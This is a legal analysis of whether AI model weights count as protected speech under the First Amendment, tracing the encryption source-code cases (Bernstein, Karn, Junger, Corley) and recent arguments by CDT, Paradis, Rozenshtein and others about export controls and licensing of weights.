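Cody regards the brief restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as another failed attempt to control software. They do illustrate the problem of substitutes. Anthropic said the order was prompted by the model reading a body of code and fixing its flaws. The order left GPT-5.5 available, though according to Anthropic that model and others could do the same thing.

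But GPT-5.5 was a closed American model, so the government could have restricted it too, which it could not do with a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Cody takes the lifting of the controls as a sign that they were hard to sustain, but officials lifted them only after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have got the safeguards it wanted.

Although the directive did not test controls on published weights, it may have made open models more attractive. Coin Center argues that foreign companies do not want to depend on American models that the US government can cut off. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to play down fears of such a "kill switch".

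## Are model weights protected speech, as encryption source code was held to be?

No US court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. Between 1996 and 2001, several courts held that source code was speech under the First Amendment. But the best-known of those opinions lost its legal force within five months, and courts that called code speech did not always strike down the restriction on it. The judges in the encryption cases also relied on programmers' ability to read source code, and nobody can read weights in the same way.

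### How courts test limits on speech

The government can restrict speech if it has a good enough justification. How good depends on the kind of restriction:

- **Prior restraint:** A rule that forbids publication in advance or makes people get permission first, such as a licence requirement. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.
- **Strict scrutiny:** The usual test for a law that restricts speech because of what it says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.
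- **Intermediate scrutiny:** The usual test for a law that has another purpose and restricts speech only as a side effect. The law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech more than it needs to.

Courts would apply strict scrutiny to a law against pamphlets that criticise the army, but intermediate scrutiny to a law against loudspeakers at night, even though the loudspeaker law also silences some political speeches.

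### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that the source code was a defence article, and in October 1993 it gave the same answer about his academic paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and the department told him only afterwards that the paper was not subject to export controls.

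In April 1996, in *Bernstein vs. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case. She found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She added that even object code "operates as a 'language'", because it still contains the text of the source program in translated form. At that stage Bernstein only had to show that his claim was not frivolous. But Patel later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, in December 1996 for the State Department's rules and in August 1997 for the Commerce Department's.

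The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost by two votes to one. The majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), was narrower than Patel's because it dealt only with source code, which the majority described as "meant to be read and understood by humans". Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. As Rozenshtein points out, the judges expressly declined to rule on object code.

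The majority objected to how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The majority also thought it irrelevant that the rules covered only exports, because the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him.

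In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein then challenged the new rules. At a hearing in October 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, according to Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

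The case record does not show the settlement between Bernstein and the State Department that Rozenshtein describes. Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, says that Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein had not shown that the rules threatened him personally, and so lacked standing. A 2003 blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, argues that the government avoided a binding decision by softening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Other judges have cited the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, but they do not have to follow it.

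### Karn, Junger and Corley

The programmer Phil Karn was free to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, but he needed a licence to export a diskette containing source code printed in the book. He sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the control because the government was worried about how easily foreigners could use the disk to encrypt messages, not about the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the export rules had changed.

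Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It too chose intermediate scrutiny, because the export rules targeted what the code could do. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rules would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back to the trial judge without striking down the rules, although CDT told NTIA that it had ruled against the government.

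*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that both source code and object code can be speech, reasoning that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English. But the court upheld an order barring a website from distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally.

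Both sides can therefore cite *Corley*. It is the best appeals court authority for protecting material that only a machine can conveniently read. But the government could also use it to defend a restriction on weights, by arguing that the restriction targets a model's ability to break into computers, not any idea the weights express.

### The case for protecting weights

CDT argued to NTIA in 2024 that model weights are protected speech. It acknowledged that weights are not code but something closer to a huge database of the connections between pieces of words, that people cannot understand them directly, and that this might matter to a court. But it argued that weights are more expressive than encryption software because they reflect a vast amount of human language and imagery. It called them "uniquely" expressive because a user can "read" them by running the model, and receives text or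 pictures that may help with art, study or research.

The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation of new technology, compared weights to object code in its *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024). The comment quoted Patel's 1996 comparison of object code to a player piano's paper roll. The holes in the roll direct the instrument and mean nothing to most musicians, but the music is still protected. Chilson and Whitehair argued that weights likewise communicate with the computer that runs the model. They added that requiring developers to train models to answer in ways the government prefers would restrict content and should face strict scrutiny.

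The second point is stronger than the first. A law that made chatbots praise the President would plainly be an attempt to control ideas. But the piano roll comparison comes from Patel's trial court opinion, and the appeals judges who later agreed with her chose not to extend their ruling to object code. *Corley* supports the comparison better, though the court in that case upheld the restriction.

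In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis avoids comparing weights to code. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, from its weights, which are data. He accepts that the government has some room to regulate algorithms, because courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on distributing instructions. But he argues that a language model's weights encode a body of human writing, and that restricting them means restricting speech itself.

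Paradis relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed how social media companies select and arrange users' posts. The court said that presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is expressive. Paradis argues that developers do something similar when they choose and weight the text for training. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He therefore thinks that laws targeting the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. He does not make the same claim for models that play Go or predict how proteins fold.

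The Fox News example shows that a developer can build a point of view into a model. It would be a strong argument against a law that banned one of the two models for its politics, but a weaker one against a law that covered both because either could be used to attack a power grid. A model also differs from the compilations in *NetChoice*, because a social media feed shows posts the company selected, whereas a language model mostly produces new text that was in none of its training documents.

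### The case against

Rozenshtein argues that weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. He compares a few lines of source code for a toy model with a list of its weights. Anyone with basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated tools. Programmers can use source code to explain ideas to one another, but he thinks they can almost never use weights that way.

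He also considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, since a page of earthquake sensor readings is hard to understand too. He answers that people mostly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights do not count as speech just because publishing them teaches researchers how a model works. He draws on the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the reasoning in *Junger*. Kerr argued that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act, including bank robbery.

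Kerr's objection defeats the claim that weights are speech merely because people can learn from them. It does not address the argument by CDT and Paradis that weights carry the language and ideas in the training data as well as information about themselves.

Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, just as they have a right to play video games, and restricting weights might interfere with that right. He thinks this rarely matters, because most users run closed models over the internet and don't need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

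Later in 2024 he and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have made it hard to publish the weights of a very large model unless the developer could reasonably rule out abilities such as helping to make mass-casualty weapons. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, adds an argument about who is speaking. No person writes the weights, because training sets them automatically, and the developer cannot foresee what a model will say. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about.

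The three professors regard general AI models as tools for expression, which they think deserve some protection, but less than speech itself. They argue that a state could block the release of a model that would help design a bioweapon, just as it can ban outdoor burning during a dry year even though the ban stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect courts to strike down a law under which officials rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

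### Recordings and digital images

Paradis replies that people cannot read most electronic speech in its raw form either. A CD-ROM stores its contents as tiny marks, and a digital image is a list of numbers until software turns it into a picture. Courts protect both. The First Amendment also protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning, as fully as song lyrics. He concludes that existing law does not require speech to be intelligible before a machine decodes it.

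The comparison to a CD is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers cannot be speech, but it does not settle the matter. Decoding a CD returns the song that the musicians recorded, while running a model produces an answer that nobody wrote beforehand and that may depend on the user's question and on chance. Paradis acknowledges that a language model changes its source material far more than a compressed file does, and that it generally does not convey a specific idea as a sentence does. He thinks current doctrine gives no reason why those differences should matter. His opponents think they mean that the developer is not communicating anything in particular.

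### Printing a model

MIT Press put PGP beyond the export rules by printing its source code as a book. Printing a model with 70 billion weights at 2,000 weights a page would take 35 million pages, or 70,000 volumes of 500 pages each. A scanner reading 100 pages a minute would have to run continuously for about eight months to read them all. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 1.4 billion pages.

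An exemption for printed weights would therefore be of little use for a large model. But the calculation does not prove that weights fall outside the First Amendment, since a text as long as an encyclopedia is still protected. A model with only a million weights would fit in one 500-page book, and its pages would be just as unreadable. The exemption for printed code also came from officials, who chose to include it in the export rules, rather than from a court.

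The example gives Rozenshtein some factual support. Programmers could learn how PGP worked by reading the book, so its publisher was plausibly communicating with them, whereas nobody would print 35 million pages of numbers for people to read.

### Scholarship and court rulings since 2025

The closest court decision concerns a model's output, not its weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

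In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) calls that ruling wrong and argues that the law should start with the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court held that Americans had a right to receive the material, whoever wrote it. Barthold thinks they have the same right to receive text from an AI model. Salib had argued the opposite in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), reasoning that the text expresses neither the developer's views nor the user's.

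Even if courts accepted Barthold's view, a ban on publishing weights might survive, because readers could still question closed models. But they would get only the answers that the companies running those models allowed. The argument against the ban would be stronger if the government also restricted closed models.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, accept that people may have a right to receive a model's answers, but argue that weights are mainly functional and that sharing them is conduct rather than speech. Treating the sharing of weights as speech would lead to a different legal test.

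| How a court might see the publication of weights | Who takes this view | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| As speech in its own right | Paradis | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| As sharing something partly expressive and partly functional, like the program in *Corley* | The three law professors, as a fallback | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no more restriction than it needs |
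| As conduct that normally expresses nothing | Trevino and Nikolich; Rozenshtein in most cases | Usually only a rational reason for the rule |

Preventing mass-casualty attacks would count as a compelling interest, so even under strict scrutiny the argument would mostly be about whether the rule is narrowly tailored. CDT doubts that a rule based on the computing power used in training would pass, because computing power does not clearly correspond to any particular danger. A rule based on tested abilities would be easier to defend.

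In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems prudent given the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, in which the judges objected above all to officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of court review. CDT had earlier said that a licensing system would need clear and objective criteria, a deadline for each decision and a prompt appeal to a judge.

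CDT also advised that courts are more likely to accept penalties after publication than a licence requirement before it. Penalties such as damages or prison are workable for most speech, but they work less well for weights because punishing the developer would not retrieve the copies.

The courts may not decide whether weights are protected speech until the government restricts someone from publishing them. The diffusion rule exempted published weights, and the June 2026 directive concerned closed models, so no developer has yet had to choose, as Bernstein did, between applying for a licence to publish and going to court.
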